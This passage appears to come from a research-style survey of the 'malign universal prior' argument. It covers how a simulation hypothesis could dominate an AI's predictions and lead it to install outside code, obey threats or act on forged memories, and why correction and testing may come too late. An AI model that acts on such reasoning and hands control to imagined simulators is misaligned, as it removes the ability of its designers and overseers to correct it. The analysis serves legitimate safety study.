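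The copy with the planted memory also opens the left valve, because it runs the same code and cannot tell that nobody ran the earlier steps. The condition keeps the possibility of forgery from ruining the decisions of an agent whose memories are real, but it doesn't expose the forgery or protect the copy. That is a good tradeoff if the copies exist only in simulations that nobody needs to worry about. But disclaiming responsibility doesn't undo the harm a copy can do in the real world. If a thief starts a real robot with a false memory of its owner's permission, the robot will act on that memory and help with the theft.

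Some forgeries also satisfy the condition. In Orseau and Ring's example, the environment erases five steps and changes one observation, but the agent has still passed through every earlier stage of the remaining history. A forger who needs to know which actions to write into a false past might find out by running the agent's code on the false observations, one step at a time. That would seem to make the false past continuous under Kosoy and Appel's definition.

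Kosoy and Appel call their definition tentative. To support it, they proved only that it depends on how a policy responds to possible inputs, not impossible ones. Kosoy told Filan that the article contained no proofs of how well such an agent would learn, though she thought simple guarantees were achievable.

### True memories and a false prediction

The simulators in the replacement case don't need to plant memories. In Kosoy and Appel's version, an agent called Mu in a hypothetical universe simulates the environment of Kappa, a superintelligent AI in ours. The simulated Kappa receives observations and chooses actions in turn from the start, so its history is continuous and it chose every action in it. Kappa must therefore count what it does in the simulation as its own choice, and must still take Mu's promises and threats into account.

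The Kappa in our universe also has a continuous history, and its history is true. Until Mu makes the simulation diverge, its record is identical to the simulated Kappa's, so no test of memory can tell them apart. Kappa also isn't deluding itself as the reinforcement-learning agent does, since it could care only about the world outside its sensors and still expect the new code to improve that world.

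Mu doesn't have to exist. Kappa would see the same things in our universe with or without a simulator elsewhere, and it would make the same choice as long as it gave the hypothesis enough weight. Better sensors and tamper-proof memory wouldn't change that weight, because it comes from Kappa's prior.

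## How a simulation hypothesis can take over an agent's predictions

Kappa installs the simulators' code only if its prior gives their hypothesis enough weight. Kosoy expects the prior to do so, because of an argument about program length that researchers have disputed since 2016.

### From a deterrent to an attack

The idea of influencing an AI through a simulation began as a safety proposal. In *Adam Elga on deterrence*, Rolf Nelson (2007) considered how people might restrain a hostile AI by convincing it that it could be in a simulation built to deter such behaviour. An AI that took this possibility seriously might behave well in the real world to avoid punishment in a simulated one. The philosopher Adam Elga had made a similar argument in 2004 about a human villain, Dr. Evil. Elga concluded, with some discomfort, that a rational Dr. Evil should give in to such a threat.

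Nelson thought the plan would probably fail but might be worth trying. The AI could destroy the world before it considered that it might be in a simulation. Its designers might also have given it an axiom that its world is not a simulation, or a goal of never yielding to rewards and punishments. Nelson considered the axiom irrational, because AIs in that position would, on average, achieve more of their goals if they accepted the possibility.

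*Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes a distant superintelligence that simulates many AIs our AI can't tell apart from itself. Our AI therefore concludes that it is probably one of the simulated AIs. If it was told to do what its programmers want, and it identifies its programmers as whoever causes the keystrokes it receives, it may decide that the superintelligence is its programmer. Using a little computing power, the superintelligence could then gain control of everything our AI would have controlled.

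The entry gives three conditions for this to work. The AI must reason about what causes its observations. It must expect distant superintelligences to care about what happens here and to choose as though their choices could affect the AI's beliefs about them. The AI's goals must depend on its beliefs about its environment.

In 2016, Paul Christiano applied the idea to the universal prior. He argued that agents in other universes could gain influence over anyone who uses that prior to make important decisions. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) restates his argument with rough estimates and replies to objections.

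### Five steps

The programs in the universal prior don't have to resemble our physics. Xu considers how a program might predict what a particular person will type next. It could simulate the person and their surroundings, the whole Earth, or the whole universe from its beginning. It could also simulate a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours, and read what the person types from their simulation.

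The prior depends only on a program's length, so the last option isn't penalized for taking longer to run. A program that simulates the whole universe may be shorter than one that simulates only the Earth, because the universe probably began in a simpler state than the Earth is in now.

Xu compares this to a version of the programming language Python in which every letter outside quotation marks must appear ten times in a row. A 1,000-letter program would then take 10,000 letters. But Python has a command, "exec", that runs quoted text as ordinary code. Writing that command takes 40 letters, so the program would need only about 1,040. Almost every long program would be shortest when written this way, and any security protections in the new language would be useless if ordinary Python lacked them. Similarly, the shortest description of our observations might work by first describing another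 universe.

The full argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some universes with very short descriptions contain intelligent agents.
2. Some of those agents want to influence other universes and will pay the cost of trying.
3. They can work out who is using the universal prior to make an important decision, and can write that person's observations somewhere in their own universe.
4. A program that simulates their universe and reads that place is shorter than one that simulates ours and reads a camera on Earth.
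5. Their hypothesis therefore outweighs ordinary physics, and they control what the prior predicts next.

If the agents write exactly what the camera records, both programs fit the data equally well and only their lengths matter.

### Simple universes with agents in them

Xu's example of a simple universe is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step depending on how many neighbours are alive. Xu allows 6 bytes for the rules, 8 bytes for a starting pattern in an 8-by-8 square, and 2 bytes for an instruction to read one cell at regular intervals, for a total of 16 bytes, or 128 bits. Xu guesses that the agent's observations contain at least a million bytes of information, so any program that reproduces them would be much longer.

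The 6-byte figure is the shortest of several that programmers have achieved in different languages, and the longest Xu mentions is 96 bytes. Xu justifies using the shortest by arguing that agents would target predictors whose reference machine makes the agents' own universe easy to describe. Xu claims no expertise about the starting pattern and doesn't show that one so small can grow into intelligent life. Xu's full range for a universe with agents is 10 to 1,000 bytes.

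*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) raises a timing problem, which it credits to Abram Demski. Intelligent life may take so long to appear that the program needs many bits to specify when to start reading. Putting intelligence directly into the program wouldn't help, since it would then be simpler to describe the predictor on Earth. Xu replies to a similar worry by noting that some enormous numbers have short descriptions, such as "ten to the power of a hundred". Agents who knew this could wait for a moment that could be described briefly.

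### Agents who think it worth the cost

Simulating other universes would take a great deal of computing power, which agents could use for other things they value. Xu answers that they would have to do much of the work only once and could then influence many universes. Some civilisations might also have so much computing power that they would hardly miss what the simulations used.

Christiano adds that the attempt need not be likely. If a civilisation makes the attempt with a probability of one in a thousand, the hypothesis that it does so is only about 10 bits longer, because 2¹⁰ is roughly a thousand. Those 10 bits matter little if the hypothesis has an advantage of 100 bits, but they could outweigh an advantage of 5 bits.

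*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* casts more doubt on the motive. The agents would have to care a great deal about universes they can never visit, which the post suggests may be a philosophical mistake. If it is, more intelligent civilisations might be less inclined to try.

Civilisations that want influence may have different goals, so their efforts could cancel out. Xu replies that weight falls so quickly with length that the simplest civilisation may dominate all the others. If a hundred civilisations have equal weight, each could act with a probability of 1% and expect a hundredth of the gains. This lottery needs no communication, but if they choose independently, there is a 37% chance that nobody acts and a 26% chance that two or more do.

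The simulators could do better by coordinating, but they would have to predict one another without contact. The 2025 post notes that this may be difficult because none of them can compute the universal prior. They might still agree on some requests. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) suggests that every simulator would like us to hand power to an AI that works out what the likely simulators want and serves them all. The code in Kosoy's replacement case could be such an AI.

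### Finding a place that the program reads

Michael Cohen doubts that agents inside a program could control its output. He treats each hypothesis as a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. The agents exist as patterns on the work tapes. The machine writes its predictions on a separate output tape, which affects nothing else, so the agents never see it. However long they studied their own physics, they could not learn whether lighting a beacon writes a 1, writes a 0 or does nothing. For every machine that writes a 1 when the beacon is lit, an equally simple machine writes a 0. Cohen concludes that malign programs do not make up most of the prior.

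Christiano replied that the agents don't have to know which machine they are in. Many programs contain the same civilisation and differ only in what they read from it. Suppose a camera has recorded 0110 and the agents want the next prediction to be 1. They write 01101 wherever a simple program might read from, such as in the most energetic events in their universe or the arrangement of giant structures. A program that reads the message with 0 and 1 swapped gets 10010, which contradicts the camera's record, so it is ruled out. Any program that reads the message and fits the record predicts a 1.

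The agents also don't need a high chance of success. Christiano compares them with a camera on Earth, whose makers did nothing to help a simple program find it. The agents, by contrast, can prepare many places at once and choose the easiest to describe.

Cohen also objected that lying would seem suicidal to agents who believe that someone is running their universe for its predictions, because they would expect a wrong prediction to end that universe. Christiano answered that nobody needs to be running their universe, because someone who uses the prior might only be reasoning about what the agents would do.

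Cohen and Christiano disagreed about whether a harmless program or a malign one would be shorter. A harmless program might search for important decisions and reproduce the data behind them without containing any agents who could later lie. Cohen guessed that this would take about 30 bits. His guesses for the steps that malign agents need, from evolving to choosing when to deceive, add up to 96 bits, or 81 after he revised one of them. On these figures, the harmless program gets at least 2⁵¹ times as much weight as the malign one. Christiano thought the malign program was far more likely to be the shorter one, but neither had a way to measure the lengths.

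A different puzzle is that no program can compute the universal prior. The agents live inside a program, so they can't calculate the prior exactly or simulate anyone who does. They would have to study an approximation that somebody could use, which would probably favour fast programs. But a program that simulates a whole universe until life evolves is extremely slow, so the agents might influence the universal prior while having almost no influence over the methods people use.

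One answer is that the agents can plan without an exact simulation. An expert on a panel of ten can guess how a government will choose between the panel's recommendations without building a copy of the government. This example makes the premise plausible but doesn't prove it, because the agents are reasoning about a prior that contains agents reasoning about the same prior, and a small error at one level could grow at the next. Nobody in the dispute has produced a mathematical model that settles whether approximate knowledge is enough.

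### What a bridge rule costs

The premise about length depends on the bridge rule, which links the physics to the agent's observations. A program that simulates our universe must specify where the camera is, when it starts recording, and how its electrical states correspond to bits. Picking one item from a trillion equally simple ones takes about 40 bits, and the universe contains far more than a trillion possible locations for the camera.

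In a review of Xu's essay, Kosoy explains the simulators' advantage with a story. Wizards summon a highly intelligent being, the Holy One, to save their world. It soon understands that world's laws, but it can't explain why it is the Holy One and not a milkmaid or some water in the sea. It works out that many simple universes contain civilisations that would want to simulate the Holy One's point of view in particular. Their existence would explain little about the world's laws, but it would explain why the being sees what it sees. The Holy One therefore decides that these civilisations are its true summoners and sets out to serve them.

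The simulators' program needs a bridge rule too, but they can keep it short by writing the data wherever their universe is easiest to read. They also search for important decisions themselves, so the program doesn't have to specify which planet or camera it is about. Xu guesses that only one universe in a million to a billion uses a reference machine that favours the simulators. Ignoring the rest saves them about 20 to 30 bits. If one decision in a thousand is important, ignoring the others saves another 10 bits.

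The table shows how a difference in length becomes a difference in weight. All the lengths are invented.

| Part of the hypothesis | Ordinary physics | Simulation hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting conditions | 400 bits | 350 bits |
| The agents' decision to intervene | None | 10 bits |
| Where and how to read the observations | 300 bits | 240 bits |
| Total | 700 bits | 600 bits |

The universal prior gives the ordinary-physics hypothesis a weight proportional to 2⁻⁷⁰⁰ and the simulation hypothesis a weight proportional to 2⁻⁶⁰⁰. The simulation hypothesis is 100 bits shorter, so the odds in its favour are 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, or about 10³⁰ to 1. As long as both hypotheses predict the same observations, nothing the agent sees will change those odds. An observation a thousand times more likely under ordinary physics would shrink the gap by about 10 bits, so it would take about ten of them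 to make the odds even.

Kosoy believes the advantage could be astronomical in this way, and she and Christiano discussed the implications for safety. A designer might tell an AI to act only when every hypothesis with more than a billionth of the total weight agrees. Christiano pointed out that this would protect the AI only if the ordinary hypothesis were within about 30 bits of the simulation hypothesis. If the gap were 100 bits, the AI would ignore ordinary physics.

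Conversely, if the simulation hypothesis is 100 bits longer, the odds are 10³⁰ to 1 in favour of ordinary physics. When the two hypotheses are close in length, a few bits can decide what the agent does. The chess agent that earns 0.8 per step installs the simulators' code if the simulation hypothesis is shorter than the ordinary one, and refuses if it is a third of a bit longer or more. Xu's estimate for the agents' universe alone ranges from 80 to 8,000 bits, which is too rough to establish which hypothesis is shorter, let alone by how much.

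*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* compares the bits needed to describe the simulators' universe with the bits saved on the bridge rule. The simulators look only for decision makers, so they avoid most of the bits needed to pick out one planet. According to the post, it is unclear whether this saving offsets the description of a second universe, but any shortfall is probably small, and the simulators don't appear to have an overwhelming advantage.

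### Many copies of the same world

The simulators don't have to live in a simpler universe. The 2025 post quotes a version by Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory, in which both universes have the same laws and differ only in their starting conditions. One contains Predictoria, a planet whose inhabitants use the universal prior. In the other, a civilisation called Adversaria has spread through its universe and built a trillion physical copies of Predictoria. Each copy contains tiny hidden machines that can interfere at crucial moments.

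A program for the real Predictoria must specify the laws, the starting conditions and the planet's location. A program for a copy must specify the same laws, Adversaria's starting conditions and the copy's location. Adversaria's technology and plans add nothing to the length, because they develop from the starting conditions. Wei Dai therefore expects each copy to have about as much weight as the original. Together, a trillion copies would outweigh the original by a trillion to one, the same advantage as a description 40 bits shorter.

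A comment under the post disputes that a trillion copies would have a trillion times the weight of one. Whether they would depends on how hard it is to locate a copy. If the program needs an extra 40 bits to specify one of the trillion, each copy has a trillionth of the weight that a single copy would have, and together they weigh no more than one. Wei Dai's conclusion holds if a copy is no harder to locate in Adversaria's universe than the original is in its own. This is possible, since the original planet is also one among a great many.

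His version also requires civilisations like ours to become civilisations like Adversaria fairly often. If only one in a million does, the trillion-to-one advantage falls to a million to one, and it disappears if only one in a trillion does.

Once a copy of Predictoria sees Adversaria interfere, it no longer matches the real planet. Wei Dai suggests that Adversaria could then shut that copy down and start another from an undisturbed version, so the copies' total weight need not fall as the real Predictoria keeps observing ordinary physics. The post replies that each hypothesis must also specify when the interference happens. Few moments have short descriptions, and such moments become rarer over time, so Predictoria should eventually learn that it isn't in such a simulation. But this could take many years, and its people might still fear interference around important decisions.

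### Predicting honestly until it matters

Xu argues that a program can predict correctly a thousand times and then give a false prediction without containing an instruction to switch. The program describes a universe, and agents in that universe choose to predict accurately until lying benefits them more. This is Xu's answer to the objection that such a program would be longer than one that always predicts correctly, because it would need the extra instruction.

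A stronger objection is that a theorem limits the universal prior's total error, so agents who keep making false predictions must lose their influence. One reviewer of Xu's essay argued that the problem should therefore disappear if the prior receives enough data before anyone uses it, though nobody can calculate how much is enough.

The same reviewer found an important exception to the theorem, which assumes that a computable process generates the data. The universal prior isn't computable, so this assumption can fail when the world responds to the prior's predictions. This happens with AIXI, whose actions depend on its predictions and affect what it sees next. The reviewer concluded that malign agents are dangerous only in settings where the universal prior was already known to work badly, and expected a good theory of embedded agents to remove the problem.

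Christiano disagreed, arguing that malign agents could predict honestly whenever somebody will check the answer, and lie only about important decisions that nobody can check in time. He saw no reason why a better theory of embedded agents would stop them. Kosoy expects such a theory to help by eliminating the complexity penalty for bridge rules, which would leave the malign hypotheses in the prior but remove their astronomical advantage.

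The 2025 post reflects a partial change of mind. Its writer had thought that a sound method of inference should reject the simulators for the same reason that Occam's razor counts against a designer of the universe, but came to accept that the universal prior has a blind spot, because none of its hypotheses starts from the fact that some machine must be making the predictions. An agent that uses this prior would be surprised to find itself in a robot and might accept a strange explanation. The post compares this to arguing, "I think, therefore God exists."

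The post nevertheless lists many conditions that must hold for the simulators to succeed. Their universe must be simple, produce life quickly and contain enough computing power. They must care about distant universes and perhaps coordinate with rivals. Our universe must be computable, and the agent must be able to reason about the simulators' universe. The post finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument but guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

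### A version without the universal prior

*"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case* argues that the universal prior isn't essential to the problem. In its story, people in a dispute with an alien civilisation must decide whether to fight or give in to the aliens' demands. They ask a highly intelligent Oracle whether their president would approve of each choice ten years later. By any ordinary calculation, fighting would turn out better.

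The Oracle reasons that a real civilisation faces such a decision only once, while simulators could easily recreate it millions of times, so it is probably in a simulation. It also thinks most civilisations have values closer to the aliens' than to ours. It therefore expects the simulators to show it an approving president if people give in and a disapproving one if they fight. It predicts approval for giving in, and the people follow its advice.

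This argument depends on the number of simulations and doesn't require a short program or a simple bridge rule. The simulators could live in a universe much like ours. But the Oracle would have to guess what they want, and some commenters think it would have no basis for a guess, because simulators with any values might exist. The reply is that even slight evidence about their values would shift the prediction, as would a request common to nearly all simulators.

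The essay attributes the bad advice to two mistakes. First, the Oracle thinks the simulators care about its observations, so it expects simulations that contain little else, but a farmer whose land goes to the aliens has much less reason to think that anyone is simulating him. Second, the people asked only how likely approval was. They should have given more weight to the case in which the decision is real, because the future of many planets depends on it, while a short simulation affects almost nothing. In the replacement case, the simulators could try to overcome this weighting by promising rewards large enough to matter despite it.

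### From the universal prior to a real machine

The universal prior could be malign without affecting any real AI, because no real AI can use it. Xu accepts that the result might therefore not matter in practice, though Christiano has applied roughly the same argument for malignity to the assumptions implicit in neural networks. The 2024 essay also expresses doubt that the problem matters much in the real world, at least in the medium term.

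Kosoy thinks this problem would affect any sufficiently powerful AI that favours simple explanations, frames its hypotheses in terms of its own actions and observations, and can work out which civilisations simple universes tend to produce. A powerful AI needs a preference for simplicity, and she considers it unsafe to rely on the AI being too weak to reason about other universes, so she thinks designers should change how it frames its hypotheses.

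Limits on computing power give some reason to doubt that a simulation hypothesis would take over. A comment on the 2025 post proposes a predictor that considers only programs below a certain length and running time. A version of the limit on total error still applies to this predictor, and it would exclude any program that simulates a whole universe, including ours. But one of the remaining programs might itself be an intelligent predictor with its own goals, and it could achieve them with a single false prediction without exceeding the limit on total error.

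Christiano thinks the universal prior's malignity is unlikely to matter much in realistic cases. He argues that a predictor makes terrible use of its resources if it finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than itself. Kosoy replies that the predictor doesn't have to run the simulators, because it can work out roughly what they would do, as the Holy One did, and act on that.

Another participant pointed out that people don't behave like the Holy One. He couldn't imagine being more than 95% confident in any argument of this kind, because he would always doubt whether he should be reasoning that way, and no such argument would persuade him to stab his family. Kosoy asked him to suppose he had become highly confident that stabbing them would send everyone to heaven and refusing would send them to hell. She noted that surgeons already cut people open for their own good. She also thought that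 a person's doubts are weak evidence of what an AI would doubt, since simulators would have more reason to target the AI.

In the discussion under Arbital's entry, Christiano distinguished an AI that gives some weight to being in a simulation from one that is 99.999% sure. The first may make a few errors, and people can limit the damage if they correct each one and no single error is catastrophic. The second could make tens of thousands. He would regard that as a failure to learn, because after about the hundredth false alarm the AI should conclude that it isn't in a simulation. A commenter objected that a distant superintelligence might really be running millions of copies, in which case the belief wouldn't be an error that experience could correct. Christiano's remedy also requires the same AI to still be running at the hundredth false alarm, but in the replacement case it replaces its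 code at the first.

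## Why a false prediction can be exposed too late

An agent can learn from a false prediction only if the prediction is tested while the agent is still in charge. The simulation hypothesis in the replacement case makes many predictions, which are tested at different times.

| Prediction | When the world tests it | Who learns the result |
|---|---|---|
| The camera will show an ordinary afternoon | Before the agent decides | The agent |
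| Installing the new code will bring a great reward | After the agent installs it | The successor |
| Refusing will bring great harm | Only if the agent refuses | Nobody, if the agent complies |

If the afternoon looked different from the prediction, the agent would drop the hypothesis and keep its code. But the agent learns that the promise is false only after acting on it. This is late falsification, in which a hypothesis is refuted only after the agent has taken an irreversible action because of it. If the agent complies, the threat is never tested, because it is an off-policy prediction, a prediction about what would follow an action the agent doesn't take.

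### Waiting and testing

An agent in doubt would learn nothing here by waiting for more evidence. The simulation hypothesis and the ordinary one assign the same probability to everything the agent sees before the replacement, so those observations do not change the odds between the two, however many there are.

The simulators would take this into account when deciding when to make a false prediction. A commenter on *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, a post about the malign universal prior, expects attackers to design a hypothesis that departs from the truth only at late times. If so, a long period of passive observation would not protect the agent.

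An experiment might work better than waiting, but the agent has to want to run it. Suppose that keeping its code is worth 0.8 in the ordinary world and 0 in the simulation, while replacing it is worth 0 in the ordinary world and 1 in the simulation. If the simulation has probability *p*, replacing the code has an expected value of *p* and keeping it has an expected value of 0.8(1 − *p*). Replacing is therefore worth more when *p* is above 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44, which is the same threshold as the chess agent's.

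Suppose the simulation hypothesis is ten bits shorter than the ordinary one, so the odds are 1,024 to 1 in its favour. Somebody offers the agent a test that would reveal the true hypothesis before the agent has to choose.

| | Simulation (probability 0.9990) | Ordinary world (probability 0.0010) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the code | 1 | 0 | 0.9990 |
| Keep the code | 0 | 0.8 | 0.0008 |
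| Take the test, then choose | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9998 |

In the ordinary world, the test would save 0.8, and a designer who knows that the world is ordinary would value it at almost that much. The agent values it at about 0.0008, a thousandth as much, because it is almost certain that the test will confirm what it already believes.

The test's value to the agent peaks at 0.44, when the agent is indifferent between keeping and replacing its code. If *p* is below the threshold, the test is worth *p*, and if *p* is above it, the test is worth 0.8(1 − *p*). The value drops to 0.08 when *p* is 0.9 and to 0.008 when *p* is 0.99. An agent with a malign prior reaches the decision with *p* already close to 1, so it places almost no value on the test, even though only the test could save it from wrongly replacing its code.

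Even a test that carries no penalty may not be worth the delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, taking the test and acting one step later is worth 0.9 × 0.9998, or about 0.90. Installing the code at once is worth 0.9990, so the agent would do that instead. It would wait one step only if its discount factor were above about 0.9992.

In the replacement case, no such test exists, because the simulators make the simulation match our world until the agent acts. The agent can therefore experiment only by making the choice.

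### What refusing would reveal

The simulation hypothesis predicts harm if the agent keeps its code. In the ordinary world no harm comes, so the hypothesis loses its weight. The agent still has its old code and can use what it has learned. Installing the new code would refute the hypothesis just as surely, but only the successor would receive the evidence.

A designer would therefore want the agent to refuse, if only to see what happens. But the agent expects to lose 0.9990 − 0.0008, or about 0.998, by refusing, which is nearly everything it could win.

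One refusal may not be enough either. Suppose that, under the simulation hypothesis, there is a one in a thousand chance that the simulators won't carry out their threat. If the agent refuses once and nothing happens, the odds that it is in a simulation fall from 1,024 to 1 to about 1.02 to 1. That is still a probability of 0.506, which is above 0.44, so the agent will install the code if it gets a second chance. A second uneventful refusal would bring the odds down to about 1 to 1,000. The simulators could also threaten harm in ten years' time, and the agent would then learn nothing from refusing until those years had passed.

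The threat affects the agent's choice more than the promise does. With the promise alone, keeping its code is worth 0.8 in both worlds, so the agent replaces it only if the simulation's probability is above 0.8. With the threat alone, the threshold is 0.5, assuming an agent that complies still earns its usual 0.8 in the simulation. At odds of 1,024 to 1, either the threat or the promise is enough to make the agent replace its code.

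The successor also cannot refute a hypothesis that contains a threat but no promise. The hypothesis predicts that ordinary events will follow if the agent complies, and they do, so the successor could study its whole history without finding a false prediction.

Two participants in the discussion under *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* disagreed about how much experience would protect the agent. One argued that the agent starts to learn as soon as the simulation hypothesis and its rival make different predictions, for instance when a promised reward doesn't arrive. He added that threats may stay credible longer than promises, because the simulators may threaten to punish only actions that the agent avoids. The other answered that the agent might first have to do something irreversible to earn the reward, such as building a copy of the simulators' agent and giving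 it all power. Both can be right, because the evidence can arrive after the agent has given up control.

### A limit on mistakes

The limit on total log loss also limits how often the agent can be badly wrong. Suppose the world is deterministic, so that only one observation can follow any given history and action, and the true hypothesis has prior weight 2⁻ᵏ. The agent will then give the actual outcome a probability of one half or less no more than *k* times. The proof takes two steps:

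1. Multiply together the probabilities that the agent gave to everything that happened. The product is the probability it gave to the whole record at the start, which is at least 2⁻ᵏ, because the true hypothesis had that much weight and predicted the record with certainty.
2. Each outcome that the agent gave a probability of one half or less at least halves the product, and no outcome can raise it. After *n* such mistakes, the product is at most 2⁻ⁿ, so *n* can't be greater than *k*.

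In *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007) call the fact behind the first step "dominance" and consider it the most important property of a Bayesian mixture.

In the example, the ordinary hypothesis has a weight of 1/1025, so *k* is just over 10. The agent can make at most ten such mistakes ever, but one is enough to make it install the code. When it does so and no reward comes, it sees an outcome to which it gave a probability of 1/1025. This adds ten bits of log loss, the most it can ever incur. With only these two hypotheses, it would have predicted perfectly from then on.

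The theorem does not limit when the mistakes can happen. If the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution, a forecaster's error is typically proportional to 1/√*n* after *n* observations, so its prediction after 10,000 draws should be fairly accurate. Chernov and colleagues note that the universal prior covers too many possible worlds to allow any useful statement of this kind about the error at a particular step.

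They do show that experience can reduce the errors still to come. In their example, a predictor sees the same picture again and again. If the picture has 512 by 512 pixels and random colours, it takes about 6.3 million bits to describe, so the original bound permits millions of errors. Anyone who had seen the picture a few times would expect to see it again. Their new bound reflects this by allowing only a small, constant amount of further error after the first picture.

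The picture helps the predictor because it contains information the predictor lacked, but the agent's record contains nothing that favours the ordinary hypothesis over the simulation. We can bound the agent's remaining mistakes by restarting the proof at the present moment, with the ordinary hypothesis's posterior weight in place of its prior weight. That weight is still 1/1025 after a million observations, so the agent can still make up to ten mistakes.

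Chernov and colleagues' bound doesn't rule this out. It includes a term for the length of the record, which can reach about 40 bits after a million observations, and an additive constant that depends on the reference machine. Either term would easily be larger than the ten bits that ruin the agent.

### Errors and harm

An agent that makes very few errors can still do great harm, because some errors are more harmful than others. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a patient who has a 10% chance of cancer. Failing to treat a real cancer has a loss of 1, and treating or testing a healthy patient has a loss of 0.01. The expected loss is 0.009 if the doctor assumes cancer and 0.1 if the doctor assumes health, so the doctor should assume cancer even though it is less likely.

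They also bound the agent's expected total loss. If the loss from each decision is between 0 and 1, and someone who knew the truth would lose nothing, this total is at most 2 ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis. For the agent with odds of 1,024 to 1, the bound is about 13.9.

This bound doesn't protect the agent, because it covers only decisions that don't affect what happens next. For example, a wrong forecast on Tuesday doesn't change Wednesday's weather. An agent that replaces its code also gives up every later decision. If it would have earned 0.8 at each step, its loss passes 13.9 by the eighteenth step and keeps growing.

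Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, treat the payoff in each round as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and multiply the payoffs instead of adding them. If an agent is perfectly safe in 999 rounds and certain to cause a catastrophe in one, its average payoff is 0.999, but the product is 0.

A limit on the number of errors is useful if each error does little harm. An agent that makes at most ten mistakes, each causing a loss of at most 0.001, loses at most 0.01 in total. Christiano relies on this in *low stakes alignment*. When a system's inputs change, it may behave badly for a while, but its developers can keep retraining it on the new data until it adapts. If each decision matters little, the system does little harm in total while it adapts. He compares this argument to a bound on regret, which is the difference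 between what a learner earns and what the best policy would have earned. However, he says that one usually can't prove much of interest for models such as neural networks.

If an AI makes only a few errors about being in a simulation, Christiano's remedy is for people to correct each one. This also requires that a few errors never do serious damage, which he calls a very hard requirement in his comments under Arbital's entry. The same error can appear in every prediction system at once and persist until a person intervenes.

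A Bayesian agent would have to be extraordinarily confident to make tens of thousands of such errors, as in the case that worries Christiano more. If it is 99.999% sure that it is in a simulation, it gives the ordinary hypothesis a weight of about 2⁻¹⁷, so in a deterministic world it could be badly wrong at most sixteen times. To make tens of thousands of errors at that level of confidence, it would have to fail to apply what it learned from one false alarm to the next, which fits Christiano's description of the case as a failure of learning.

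Christiano also doubts that AIXI would be confident enough for this. The universal prior includes every computable predictor, and some fairly simple ones predict as though the argument for being in a simulation were wrong. He was willing to debate whether AIXI would give the simulation a probability of 50% or 99.999%, but hoped everyone could agree that the probability would be below a number he wrote with more than two dozen nines. Kosoy's example of a 100-bit advantage would require about thirty nines. Either level of confidence permits far fewer than tens of thousands of errors, but is far more than the replacement case requires.

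### Interventions that become rarer

If the simulators' hypothesis predicts some chance of earlier interference, it could lose weight before the agent acts. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* relies on this when it argues that Predictoria should eventually stop expecting interference, because pivotal moments become rarer. Counting shows how quickly they become rarer. Only 1,023 binary descriptions are shorter than ten bits, so they can pick out at most about one in a thousand of the first million steps, and one in a million of the first billion.

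Suppose that, under the simulation hypothesis, the simulators will interfere at one of 2,000 pivotal moments, all equally likely. Each moment that passes without interference lowers the odds in the hypothesis's favor by 1/2,000 of their starting value. If the odds start at 1,024 to 1, they are 512 to 1 after 1,000 uneventful moments and still about 5 to 1 after 1,990.

This argument is stronger than those odds suggest, because a simulation hypothesis that spreads interference over many moments also weakens each threat. At the first of the 2,000 moments, the chance of interference under that hypothesis is only 1 in 2,000, so the agent has much less reason to obey. The simulators could avoid this by interfering only when the agent can replace its code. Every earlier moment would then pass as the hypothesis predicts, and the odds would not change. The simulators could recognise the occasion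 themselves, so their program would need no separate instruction for it.

### Threats that the agent never tests

In Filan's variant of the replacement case, the agent obeys a long list of instructions because it expects terrible punishment if it doesn't. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that an agent can hold such a belief forever, even with a prior that gives some weight to every computable environment.

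The construction starts with any policy that a computer could carry out and any small positive number ε. The environment behaves exactly as the agent's original prior predicts for as long as the agent follows the policy. The first time the agent deviates from the policy, the environment sends it to "hell", where it receives a reward of 0 forever.

The new prior gives this environment, hell, a weight of 1/2 and multiplies all the original weights by ε/2. Every environment that had positive weight still has positive weight. Rescaling the weights to sum to one gives hell 1/(1 + ε) and the original prior ε/(1 + ε).

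For example, let ε be 0.1, so the hell environment has a weight of about 0.91 and the original prior about 0.09. Value here is a weighted average of rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose the policy earns 0.2. Any departure from it is worth 0 under the hell environment and at most 1 under the original prior, so the agent values departing at no more than about 0.09. It therefore keeps following the policy, even if it could earn 1 by doing something else.

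While the agent follows the policy, its belief in the hell environment stays at 0.91, because that environment and the original prior assign the same probability to everything that can happen. The agent will consider deviating from the policy only if the policy's expected value falls to ε or below, since it then has little value left to lose.

Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior because it can make the agent conform to any ideology. In one of their examples, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can keep the agent following a policy that predicts only every third bit correctly, for an average reward of 1/3, although random guessing would average 1/2. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), presents a version in which every environment has a twin that is identical as long as the agent follows the policy and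 becomes hell if it stops. The prior gives the twin much more weight than the original.

This is consistent with the theorems about prediction. AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy still converges to the truth. It learns to predict what it sees, but its beliefs about the consequences of actions it doesn't take may remain as wrong as they were at the start. The limit on mistakes counts only predictions about things that happened, so the agent can be wrong about hell without that error counting toward the limit.

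An agent that also predicts its own actions can have the same problem. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the embedded agents they study come to act almost optimally according to their own beliefs about the universe. An agent can do this and still have a false belief about what would follow an action it never takes.

A threat to later rewards can't deter an agent that cares only about its next one. Leike and Hutter also exclude a class of environments in which an agent can always get back to any state it has left, provided that the agent looks further and further ahead as time passes. Such an agent has reason to find out what its other actions do, and the environment has no hell that would keep it from recovering.

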